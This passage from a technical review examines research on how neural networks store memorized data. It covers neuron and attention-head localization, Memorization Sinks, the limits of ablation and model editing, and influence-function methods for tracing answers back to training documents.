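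Dentan and colleagues dispute that the number of copies separates two mechanisms. They compared 54 ways of sorting memorized passages by attention patterns, and the two best ignored the number of copies. Passages that the model recalled rather than guessed stood out for their attention links between neighboring tokens in the top layers, which fits the idea that nearby words help to fill in the text. Both findings can be true, because Eichin and colleagues measured how training changes the weights, while Dentan and colleagues examined how the trained model moves information between tokens. The model could use the same attention mechanism for passages that needed different amounts of repetition during training.

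Eichin and colleagues also zeroed very few weights inside Pythia-1B, chosen for their part in memorizing the sampled passages. The model stopped reproducing those passages, while its error on other text rose only slightly. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. One head probably doesn't store all these passages, but recalling them may depend on it. If so, memorized text could have machinery of its own without each passage having its own units. The researchers caution that the effects of these edits on other predictions remain unclear.

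The order of learning also doesn't show whether memorized answers have separate machinery. In Pythia-1B, memorization and basic grammar developed together. By training step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, and its score on a grammar test leveled off at about the same time.

### Neurons that distinguish memorized from computed answers

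In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that memorization and generalization use distinct sets of neurons. In one task, models added four numbers. Whenever the last two formed one of ten chosen pairs, such as 91 and 497, the training answer was a made-up code instead of the total. In the other task, models had to infer a character's color from clues in a short text, but training had also linked each name to a color.

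The researchers used models that sometimes gave the memorized answer and sometimes the computed one. They collected pairs of nearly identical prompts with different outcomes. For instance, swapping the first two numbers in a sum could change the output from the code to the total. They calculated how much each neuron's activation differed between the two outcomes. The differences were small in early layers and larger in later ones.

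To test whether these neurons affect the answer, the researchers selected the 5–10% most closely related to the outcome and shifted their activations toward the opposite behavior. As a control, they applied shifts of the same size to random neurons. The table gives the percentage of outputs that ended up as the intended kind of answer:

| Model and task | Intended change | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
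|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, addition | memorized to computed | 70.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, addition | computed to memorized | 67.6 | 0 |
| GPT-2, colors | memorized to computed | 83.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-2, colors | computed to memorized | 35.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2, addition | memorized to computed | 92.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, addition | computed to memorized | 66.7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, colors | memorized to computed | 65.9 | 73.2 |
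| Llama 3.2, colors | computed to memorized | 50.9 | 1.8 |

The selected neurons clearly influence the answer in most cases. The exception is Llama 3.2 on colors, where random shifts replaced memorized answers with computed ones more often than targeted shifts did. The paper also concludes that memorization is much more fragile than generalization, but the difference in GPT-2 is modest. After random shifts, 86.8% of memorized colors and 95.2% of inferred colors stayed the same.

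It is less clear that the neurons belong to separate mechanisms. By the later layers, a model is close to producing either a code or a number, so neurons that favor one output would activate differently even if all the earlier computation were shared. In the addition networks of Du and colleagues, the memorized answer likewise took over mainly in the last layer, after the model had begun to work out the true sum.

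Shifting neurons selected on the addition task changed inferred colors to memorized ones in 22.8% of cases in the color task. This suggests that the neurons have a more general role than promoting certain outputs. The reverse transfer, from colors to addition, succeeded in only 9.3% of cases.

The memorized answers in the addition task are also an unusual kind of memory, because the models gave the code for 91 and 497 even when the first two numbers were new. If the whole sum counts as the input, the models were applying a heuristic.

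### Training that keeps the two apart

Whether memorized text shares machinery with general abilities depends partly on how the network learns. Ghosal and colleagues analyzed a simplified linear network that could store a memorized example either in separate features or in the features it uses for everything else. They proved, under certain assumptions, that ordinary training does not lead to separate storage, because it tends toward small weights and reusing existing features requires smaller ones. In grokking, by contrast, a tendency toward small weights helps remove memorized answers, because a rule can replace them.

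A simple remedy would be to let repeated passages update only a reserved group of neurons and let all other text update only the remaining, general neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues tried this, the model learned more slowly, partly because the repeated passages could not update the general neurons. Removing the reserved neurons also worsened predictions on new text, and the damage grew as training continued. The reserved neurons had been active while the general neurons were being trained, so the general neurons had come to depend on their output.

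Memorization Sinks, the proposed alternative, adapts example-tied dropout to language models. Each passage has an identification number that determines which of the reserved neurons, called sinks, are active when the model trains on it, so repetitions of a passage always use the same sinks. In small-scale tests, 70% of the MLP neurons were general neurons, which were always active, and each passage activated 30% of the remaining neurons, the sinks. Many passages shared each sink because there were far fewer sinks than passages. But each sink was still inactive most of the time, which kept the general neurons from relying on it.

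The researchers tested Memorization Sinks on children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times in the training data. An ordinary model's error on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. When the researchers trained a model with sinks and then deleted them, its error on those stories was about 66% of that of a model that hadn't memorized them. On new stories, the model without its sinks did about as well as the ordinary one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, the method closed at least half of the gap between the error on repeated stories and the error on new ones. The separation is therefore useful but incomplete, and the shared neurons probably still contain some of the memorized text.

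The method fails when each passage activates too many sinks, such as 70% of them, probably because other passages then overwrite what the sinks have stored. In smaller models, the general neurons alone do less well on new text. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the passages after the sinks are removed.

Another difficulty is that the method needs mostly correct identification numbers. It still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong number, but it was much less effective at 50%. In real training data, copies of a license or a news article often differ by a few words, and a developer would have to recognize them as the same passage to give them the same number.

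## Whether there is a single location to find

Memorization Sinks gives each passage a known set of neurons. In a model trained the ordinary way, researchers have to search for the neurons behind a memorized passage, usually by ranking all the units and listing the top ones. This produces a list even if the model stores the passage in many places. Researchers have therefore tested the lists by planting information in locations they chose and by deleting the listed units to see what survives.

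### Planting a sentence in known neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five localization methods on two benchmarks. For the first, they took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and language models trained on older text. They treated each sentence separately:

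1. Choose a random 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons.
2. Train only the output weights of those neurons until the model has memorized the sentence, leaving all other weights unchanged.
3. Use a localization method to list the 0.5% of neurons in each layer that seem most responsible for the sentence.
4. Calculate the share of the chosen neurons that appear on the list.

The best method overall, Hard Concrete, learns an on-off switch for each neuron, keeping as few neurons on as it can while the model still produces the sentence. In Pythia-6.9B, its list included 82.3% of the chosen neurons, compared with the 0.5% a random list would include.

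Most of the listed neurons were still wrong, because the list was five times as long as the set of correct neurons. In a model with 500,000 neurons, 500 would hold the sentence and the list would have 2,500 entries, about 412 of them correct. When Chang and colleagues shortened the list to the true number of neurons, it included 46.4% of the correct ones.

This benchmark shows that a method can find a small location when there is one. Because the researchers forced the model to use neurons they had chosen, the results aren't evidence that ordinary training creates small locations. They also point out that some of those neurons may contribute nothing to the sentence, so a method could lose points for correctly leaving them out.

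### Deleting the neurons a method finds

The second benchmark uses passages that models memorized during their original training, so nobody knows which neurons store them. For Pythia-6.9B, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages that the model reproduced almost exactly, and set five aside for tuning the methods. For each of the others, they zeroed the 0.5% of neurons that a method identified in every layer except the lowest. They then measured how many of the passage's last 48 tokens the model still predicted correctly when given the true text up to that point. They also measured this on the other memorized passages, which a precise deletion should leave intact.

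The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B on both benchmarks. Slimming resembles Hard Concrete but lets switches be partly on. Integrated gradients estimates a neuron's influence by raising activations gradually from zero to their normal values. The activations method ranks neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output.

| Method | Planted neurons found (%) | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages (points) |
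|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 71.0 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 59.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every method did far better than chance and damaged the target passage more than the other passages. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks rank the methods consistently. This is true of their results overall, but in this table the activations method found more planted neurons than integrated gradients did and still erased less of the target passage. Success with planted sentences therefore only partly predicts success with naturally memorized ones.

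Hard Concrete also caused the most damage to other passages, partly because it removed more of the target. With only 0.1% of the neurons zeroed, it lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 points on other passages, which is slightly more selective than integrated gradients at 0.5%.

In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons for one mailing address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may be too imprecise to separate related passages, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, and Chang and colleagues leave the question open.

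They also tested whether a passage depends on a single layer by zeroing the same number of neurons in one layer of GPT2-XL instead of across many. This erased much less of the target passage, except in the lowest layer, where it harmed all the memorized passages. The result suggests that no single layer contains the whole memory of a passage.

### An attention head that picks out rare words

A search can't find anything in the parts of a model it leaves out. Chang and colleagues considered only MLP neurons, and Dentan and colleagues considered only attention weights. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues searched both the MLP and attention layers of GPT-Neo-125M, the model in which Lasy and colleagues looked for circuits that start and continue recall. Stoehr and colleagues compared 442 memorized paragraphs, which the model continued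 perfectly for 50 tokens, with 12,422 others that it continued correctly for at most 10 tokens.

In one experiment, researchers replaced single tokens in the opening of a paragraph with random ones. In one case, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, left only 5 of the 50 tokens that followed the opening correct. On average, though, changing one token disrupted memorized paragraphs less than others, so the model's recall often didn't depend on any particular word.

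To find the weights involved in memorization, Stoehr and colleagues compared the gradients for memorized and non-memorized paragraphs. The gradients for memorized paragraphs were relatively large in the lower layers. The researchers then looked for weights they could adjust to make the memorized paragraphs less likely while preserving the model's output on the others. Many parts of the model contributed, but one attention head in a low layer stood out.

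This head attends mainly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency and the attention it receives. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its collection of rare words and use that to retrieve the rest. But they measured the correlation on their whole collection of paragraphs, most of which the model had not memorized. The head therefore appears to attend to rare tokens in general, which could also help a lookup find the right entry.

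The researchers checked the location by training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Ten training steps erased the memorized paragraphs at least as well as training all the weights did, and with less effect on other text. Training a random 0.1% failed. This shows that the selected weights are a good place to intervene, but the test is partly circular, because weights with large gradients are the ones that most affect what the researchers wanted to change. Activation patching, which doesn't select weights this way, identified other parts of the model.

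### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

Many researchers test a localization result by editing the location they found, and take a change in the behavior as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

They located the facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token in a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

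$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, the effect would be about 0.51. Researchers usually take a high value to mean that the fact is in those layers.

Hase and colleagues made the edits with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's designers had recommended layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing effects were high around there on average. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with strong tracing effects there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

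The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures make the comparison look more decisive than it is, because ROME succeeded almost completely in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain.

Their further experiments are more informative because the edits varied more in success. They tried four editing methods and several goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added about 3 points when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which is the goal most similar to tracing.

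An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the original fact because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a strong new contribution from one layer can outweigh what several others supply. Hase and colleagues summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing identifies where information about the answer appears during a run. A successful edit shows that changing certain weights can alter the answer, which is weak evidence that those weights held the fact.

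Zeroing units is a stricter test, as Chang and colleagues argue, because it can't write a new answer into the model. But zeroing can still stop an answer without touching the place where the model stores it. The clearest example comes from research on image generators.

### Neurons that seem to hold whole images

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. It converts the user's prompt into a set of numbers called a text embedding, which guides the process. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, but some prompts from the training data lead to nearly the same training image every time.

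In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 memorized prompts to search for the neurons responsible for the copying, in the layers where the text embedding influences the image. Their method, NeMo, first finds neurons with unusually strong activations on a memorized prompt and switches off more and more of them until the generator's first step varies with the starting noise, as it does for ordinary prompts. It then switches layers and individual neurons back on to test them, and keeps on its list only the neurons that bring the copying back.

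The lists were very short, with a median of 4 neurons for images that the model copied exactly and 21 for images where it copied only the general composition. Of the exact copies, 28 depended on just one neuron. Zeroing the listed neurons reduced the similarity between exact copies and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09 on a scale where values above 0.7 usually indicate copying. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80.

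Some of the neurons are involved in copying more than one picture, so the small numbers don't show that each neuron stores a single picture. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. Hintersdorf and colleagues also caution that the neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the model carry it out.

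Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked in different layers, the MLPs, and found weights shared by many memorized images. They drew ten sets of ten memorized prompts and, for each set, selected about 1% of the MLP weights. They scored each weight by its size times the strength of its input, and kept high-ranking weights that scored higher on memorized prompts than on an empty prompt. The ten selections overlapped heavily. Deleting the weights selected with one set also reduced copying on the hundreds of memorized prompts outside it.

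The overlap is weaker evidence for a special memory region than it first appears. The selection depends partly on each weight's size, which is the same for every prompt, so the selected sets are more alike. Comparing with an empty prompt also doesn't exclude weights that respond to text in general. The effect on other memorized prompts is better evidence of a shared role. But weights involved in reproducing hundreds of different images are more likely to help the model reproduce memorized images in general than to store any particular one.

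### Other inputs that lead to the same image

Both groups tested their deletions mainly with ordinary text prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues instead searched for other text embeddings, most of which don't correspond to anything a user would type, that might still make the edited models produce the images. The table shows the share of memorized images that the model could still reproduce:

| Model | Original prompts | Other embeddings |
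|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 98% | not reported |
| After deletion with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After deletion with the method of Chavhan and colleagues | 0% | 72% |

A powerful enough search could make the generator draw almost any picture, even one it had not memorized. The researchers therefore ran the same search on images the model had not memorized, and it reproduced none of them closely enough to count as a copy. Copying them took a much longer search. This control is strong evidence that the edited models still contained information about the memorized images. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 2.0, a newer version, where other embeddings recovered all the images after NeMo and 53% after the other method.

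Kowalczuk and colleagues then asked whether all the inputs that produce one image have something in common. They ran 100 searches from random points and found 100 embeddings that produced the same memorized image. These embeddings were at least as far apart as random ones. At the generator's first step, their activations differed from one another about as much as the activations from prompts for different memorized images.

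The two deletion methods also located the memory in different places. NeMo found neurons in only four of the seven layers it searched, mostly in the first, while the method of Chavhan and colleagues selected weights throughout the model. The methods search different kinds of layer, so they could not have selected the same weights. More revealingly, a single method often selected different weights for different embeddings of the same image. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured agreement as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. For the method of Chavhan and colleagues, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and higher elsewhere, partly because two empty selections counted as perfect agreement.

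Even an agreement of 0.1 would be far above chance, because two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005. So the selections contain a consistent part. But they agreed about as well for different memorized images as for different embeddings of one image, so that part doesn't seem to be specific to the image.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local, and propose retraining all the weights. Their method repeatedly finds new embeddings that trigger a memorized image and trains the model to produce pictures with similar content but different details. It also trains on ordinary images to preserve quality. Afterward, the search recovered only 2% of the memorized images in the original model and 6% in Stable Diffusion 2.0, with no loss of general image quality. Training only a small set of added weights didn't work.

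Retraining everything is a much better defense than deleting a few neurons, although the final test used the same kind of search as the training, and a different search might find more. Its success is less convincing as evidence that the images were stored everywhere, because Hase and colleagues show that the best place to change a behavior can differ from the place that produces it. Scattered embeddings could also lead by different paths to one compact store. The differences in activations make this less likely, but the researchers compared activations only at the first of many steps, and the paths could converge later.

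### What an ablation shows when there are several routes

These results limit what anyone can conclude when a memorized answer disappears after an ablation. The argument has six steps:

1. An ablation shows what the model does without a unit on the inputs that the researcher tests.
2. If the answer disappears, the unit was necessary for the route that those inputs take to the answer.
3. Other inputs may lead to the same answer by a route that avoids the unit, as the image generators demonstrate.
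4. The disappearance therefore doesn't prove that the unit stored the answer or that the model has lost it.
5. A unit on the blocked route could do something general, such as picking out rare words, or something specific, such as recognizing one person's name. Blocking either kind stops the answer.
6. So the disappearance doesn't reveal whether the unit belongs to a lookup or to a general mechanism.

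Finding a second route to an answer doesn't show whether the model looks the answer up or calculates it. A model could store a phone number once and reach it from both a name and an address, or it could store two copies. It could also have two ways of calculating a sum. In each case, blocking one route would leave the other working.

The same problem affects the invented example. Suppose zeroing the 15 neurons breaks all 162 6-and-9 sums, including the 62 held-out ones, which points to a rule. Now suppose that, with the neurons still zeroed, writing the questions in words lets the model answer the 100 trained sums but none of the 62 held-out ones. The neurons would still be necessary for the rule, but the model would also have stored answers to the trained sums, which it can reach without those neurons.

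If correct answers to the new sums also returned, the model would still have a way to calculate them. The 15 neurons might only connect sums written in symbols to a calculation elsewhere, or the model might have a second calculation for questions in words. To find out which, researchers would need to locate the units used for questions in words and test whether sums in symbols had depended on them too.

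## Tracing an answer to training data with influence functions

Ablation shows which units an answer depends on, and the training data may show how the model came to give it. If a model looks up 36 + 49 = 85, its answer should depend mostly on the few training documents that contain this sum. If it applies a rule, the answer should depend on many documents with other sums. Leave-one-out retraining would measure this directly, but retraining a large language model once for each document is infeasible. Influence functions avoid retraining by using the finished model to estimate how its output would change if a training example had slightly more or less weight.

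### Deriving the formula

Training looks for weights *θ* that minimize *J(θ)*, the average loss over *N* examples. For a language model, the loss on a text is the negative log probability of its tokens. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give one training example *z* a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimizes *J(θ)* + *ε L(z, θ)*. Setting *ε* to 1/*N* adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/*N* removes the example.
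2. At the best weights, the total has zero slope in every direction, so ∇*J* + *ε*∇*L(z)* = 0.
3. When *ε* changes, the weights have to move to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating the equation at *ε* = 0 gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

4. The loss on a query *q*, meaning a prompt together with its answer, changes according to its own gradient:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

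Here ∇*L(q)* and ∇*L(z)* are the gradients of the losses on the query and the training example. The Hessian *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more importance to flat directions, where the weights can move far without harming the model's performance on other examples. Multiplying *I* by *ε* gives the estimated change in the query's loss. Most studies use the answer's log probability instead of its loss, which reverses the sign, so a positive influence below means the document makes the answer more likely.

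To see how accurate the estimate is, suppose a model has a single weight *θ*, outputs *θ* for every input, and has a loss of ½(*θ* − *y*)² on a target *y*. Training it on the targets 1, 2, 3 and 6 sets *θ* to their average, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last target is 3 − 6 = −3, so *dθ/dε* is 3. Removing that target means setting *ε* to −1/4, so the formula predicts that *θ* will fall by 0.75, to 2.25. Retraining without it would give 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The formula is off because it approximates a curve with a straight line, but the error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be off by 0.1%.

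### What the estimate measures in a large network

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, too many to invert exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating the curvature with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. It considered only the MLP weights and held the attention layers fixed. Researchers need to estimate the curvature only once per model and multiply the query's gradient by the inverse only once per query. The most computationally demanding step is calculating a gradient for every training document, which takes about as much computation as training the model, so researchers score only a sample of the documents.

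The derivation also assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training reached it. Large networks meet neither condition, and their Hessians may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use

$$I(z, q) \approx -\nabla \log p(q)^\top (G + \lambda \mathbb{1})^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where *p(q)* is the probability that the model gives the query's answer after its prompt, *G* is a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with its weights, 𝟙 is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a damping term that discourages large changes to the weights.

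Such estimates can differ greatly from the results of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that they were fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong for deep, wide ones. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the finished ones.
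- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining can also include the effect of training for longer.
- The formula extends a curve as a straight line.
- The calculation of the inverse is inexact.

The first three caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate estimate of how the finished model would change if it had to fit one example less well while keeping its weights and other predictions much as they were. They call this the proximal Bregman response function, and it differs from the effect of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formula.

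A network trained on too little data may never grok a rule, and a small adjustment to the finished weights can't reproduce that failure. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, so a low influence score doesn't prove that a document contributed little to a general mechanism.

### How many documents an answer depends on

To test whether an answer depends on few documents or many, a researcher can convert the positive influences into shares that add up to 1. If document *i* has share *s<sub>i</sub>*, the effective number of documents is

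$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Suppose one document holds 80% of the influence and 200 others hold 0.1% each. The sum of the squared shares is 0.64 + 0.0002, so the effective number of documents, which is the reciprocal of that sum, is about 1.6, even though 201 documents contribute. If 1,000 documents have equal shares, the effective number is 1,000. The number should be low for a lookup and high for a general mechanism.

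But a model could memorize a fact from a thousand documents that repeat it, or learn a rule from one clear explanation. So the researcher also needs to know what the influential documents contain and whether they influence other answers of the same kind.

An image classifier's answer can depend on a single training example without being a lookup. Feldman and Zhang's pairs of ImageNet photographs included 1,462 test photographs that the networks had not been trained on. For 1,298 of these, the networks' answers depended strongly on only one training photograph.

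Grosse and colleagues found a different pattern in language models, where no single document dominated. On their scale, an influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the document would raise the answer's log probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries they plotted, no document reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The influence was still very uneven. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of documents accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. But they scanned millions of documents, so the top 1% contains tens of thousands.

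They also checked whether the method could detect memorization by testing six famous passages that the model could complete. For each passage, the 100 most influential documents all contained nearly identical text, which is good evidence that the method can find stored text. But the scores varied widely. The top document had an influence of 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and only 0.009 for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*. One likely reason is that the *Anna Karenina* sentence appears so often that another copy would teach the model almost nothing. Someone who looked only for a dominant document would have missed that the model had memorized this sentence.

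### Documents with answers and documents with procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of lookup and calculation in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million training documents of 512 tokens each for their influence on the models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

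Ruis and colleagues searched for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the researchers also counted cases in which separate documents supplied the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents elsewhere in the sample contained answers to single steps, so those documents could have ranked highly but didn't. But the search found a complete answer outside the top 500 for only one arithmetic question, which makes the absence of complete answers less informative.

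The influential documents often contained a procedure instead. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and all 20 in the larger one, the top 100 documents included explanations or code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this correlation, as did control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Some of the correlation came from the formatting of the solutions, but Ruis and colleagues attribute most of it to the shared procedure.

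This correlation is fairly strong evidence that the models don't simply look up slopes. If each answer were stored separately, it would be hard to explain why a document about one pair of points helps with many other pairs. But the correlation doesn't show how general the procedure is. Ruis and colleagues chose questions that never required fractions, so a rule that works only for whole-number slopes could produce the same result.

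The spread of influence was less informative. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Yet in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the influence for mathematical questions, the opposite of what the spread test predicts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it. They also warn that the result may be noise, because the top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

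Another limitation is that the sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also did not analyze the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

Their figures suggest that finding an answer in the top documents is much more informative than not finding it. In the smaller model, the answer appeared there for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical ones, a ratio of about 7.4. It was absent for 45% of factual questions and 92.6% of mathematical ones, a ratio of about one half. If the same rates applied elsewhere, finding the answer would raise the odds of a lookup about sevenfold, while failing to find it would only halve them.

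In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to expect the answer among the top documents. They trained small language models on Wikipedia and on a collection of freely licensed text. To find out which facts depended on particular sentences, they trained other models without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that named only one part, unless that name was too common. They then tested influence functions on facts that a model knew only when those sentences were in its training data.

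Even for these facts, at most 35% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact for the models trained on freely licensed text, and at most 26% did for the models trained on Wikipedia. With one method on Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both parts and 66% mentioned only one. This is far better than a random ranking of 5 million sentences would do, but most of the top sentences didn't contain the fact.

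Some of these sentences may rank highly by mistake. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the researchers' scaling favors very short texts. Others may actually influence the answer, since frequent mentions of Paris could make "Paris" a better guess for any question about a French city. If so, a correct factual answer can combine a stored association with a rule of thumb about which names are common.

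### Copies that make a memory look weak

A document can have little influence on its own text even when the model has memorized it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, showed this with questions and answers added to the training of GPT-Neo 1.3B. They used 1,000 unique records and another 100 records in five versions each, the original and four copies, each with one random token in the answer replaced. They then trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the records.

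For each record, they measured self-influence, the average drop in the model's loss on the record when it was in the training data. They also compared the model's generated answer with the real one using BLEU, a score for overlapping wording that runs from 0 to 1:

| Records | Self-influence | BLEU | Largest influence divided by second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.1 |
| With near-copies | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.3 |

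The records with near-copies had about a third as much self-influence as those without, but the models reproduced them about five times as well. Removing one version makes little difference when a model can learn nearly the same answer from the others. The better reproduction is unsurprising, since those answers appeared more often in training, but it shows that a record can have low self-influence and still be strongly memorized.

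If several documents have similarly high influence, the researcher should check whether they are copies. Meeus and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. One image's influence on itself was 0.6680, and another training image's influence on it was 0.6681. The second image was a near-copy of the first. A researcher can group such copies as one source before calculating the effective number. A thousand copies with equal influence have an effective number of 1,000 when counted separately and 1 when grouped. For facts, this means grouping documents that state the same fact in different words, which is harder to do automatically.

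Even that won't help if the estimates fail to find the documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The facts existed nowhere else, so the researchers knew which documents had taught the model each one. They increased the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured the share of the correct documents that ranked at the top. That share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, the method of Grosse and colleagues, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for another method, TRAK. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

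Part of the problem is that well-learned tokens produce very small gradients. If the model gives a token probability *p*, its gradient under the usual loss is

$$\nabla L = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where *L*<sub>odds</sub> is −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. For a token with a probability of 99%, the usual gradient is only 1% of the alternative. The few tokens that state the fact therefore count for little, and averaging over the whole document makes them count for even less. When Yu and colleagues used the alternative loss and kept only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

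These errors bias the spread test toward classifying lookups as general mechanisms. A fact that the model has learned well from many documents can have weak, scattered influence, which is also the pattern expected from a general mechanism. Concentrated influence from documents that contain the answer is therefore better evidence of a lookup than scattered influence is of a mechanism.

### Whether the highest-ranked documents matter

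Some researchers doubt that influence functions work on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights each on 20 harmful instructions mixed with harmless ones. They then tested whether three influence methods ranked a harmful instruction as the most influential example for a harmful answer. When half the examples were harmful, the methods did so for 92.5% to 95% of Llama 2's answers. When only 8% were harmful, they did so for 0.1% to 7.3%, no better than choosing at random. For an answer about insider trading, one method selected an example about recycling paper.

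Choosing the training example with the most similar internal representation worked for 97.7% of the Llama 2 answers in the same test. The comparison favors similarity because the researchers defined success as finding an example of the same category. But it is reasonable to expect the harmful examples to be influential, since models trained only on the harmless ones remained safe. Li and colleagues attribute the influence functions' failure to errors in the inverse Hessian, incomplete training, and large changes in weights that need not produce large changes in behavior. They did not test EK-FAC, so the failure may not extend to the estimates used by Grosse, Ruis and their colleagues.

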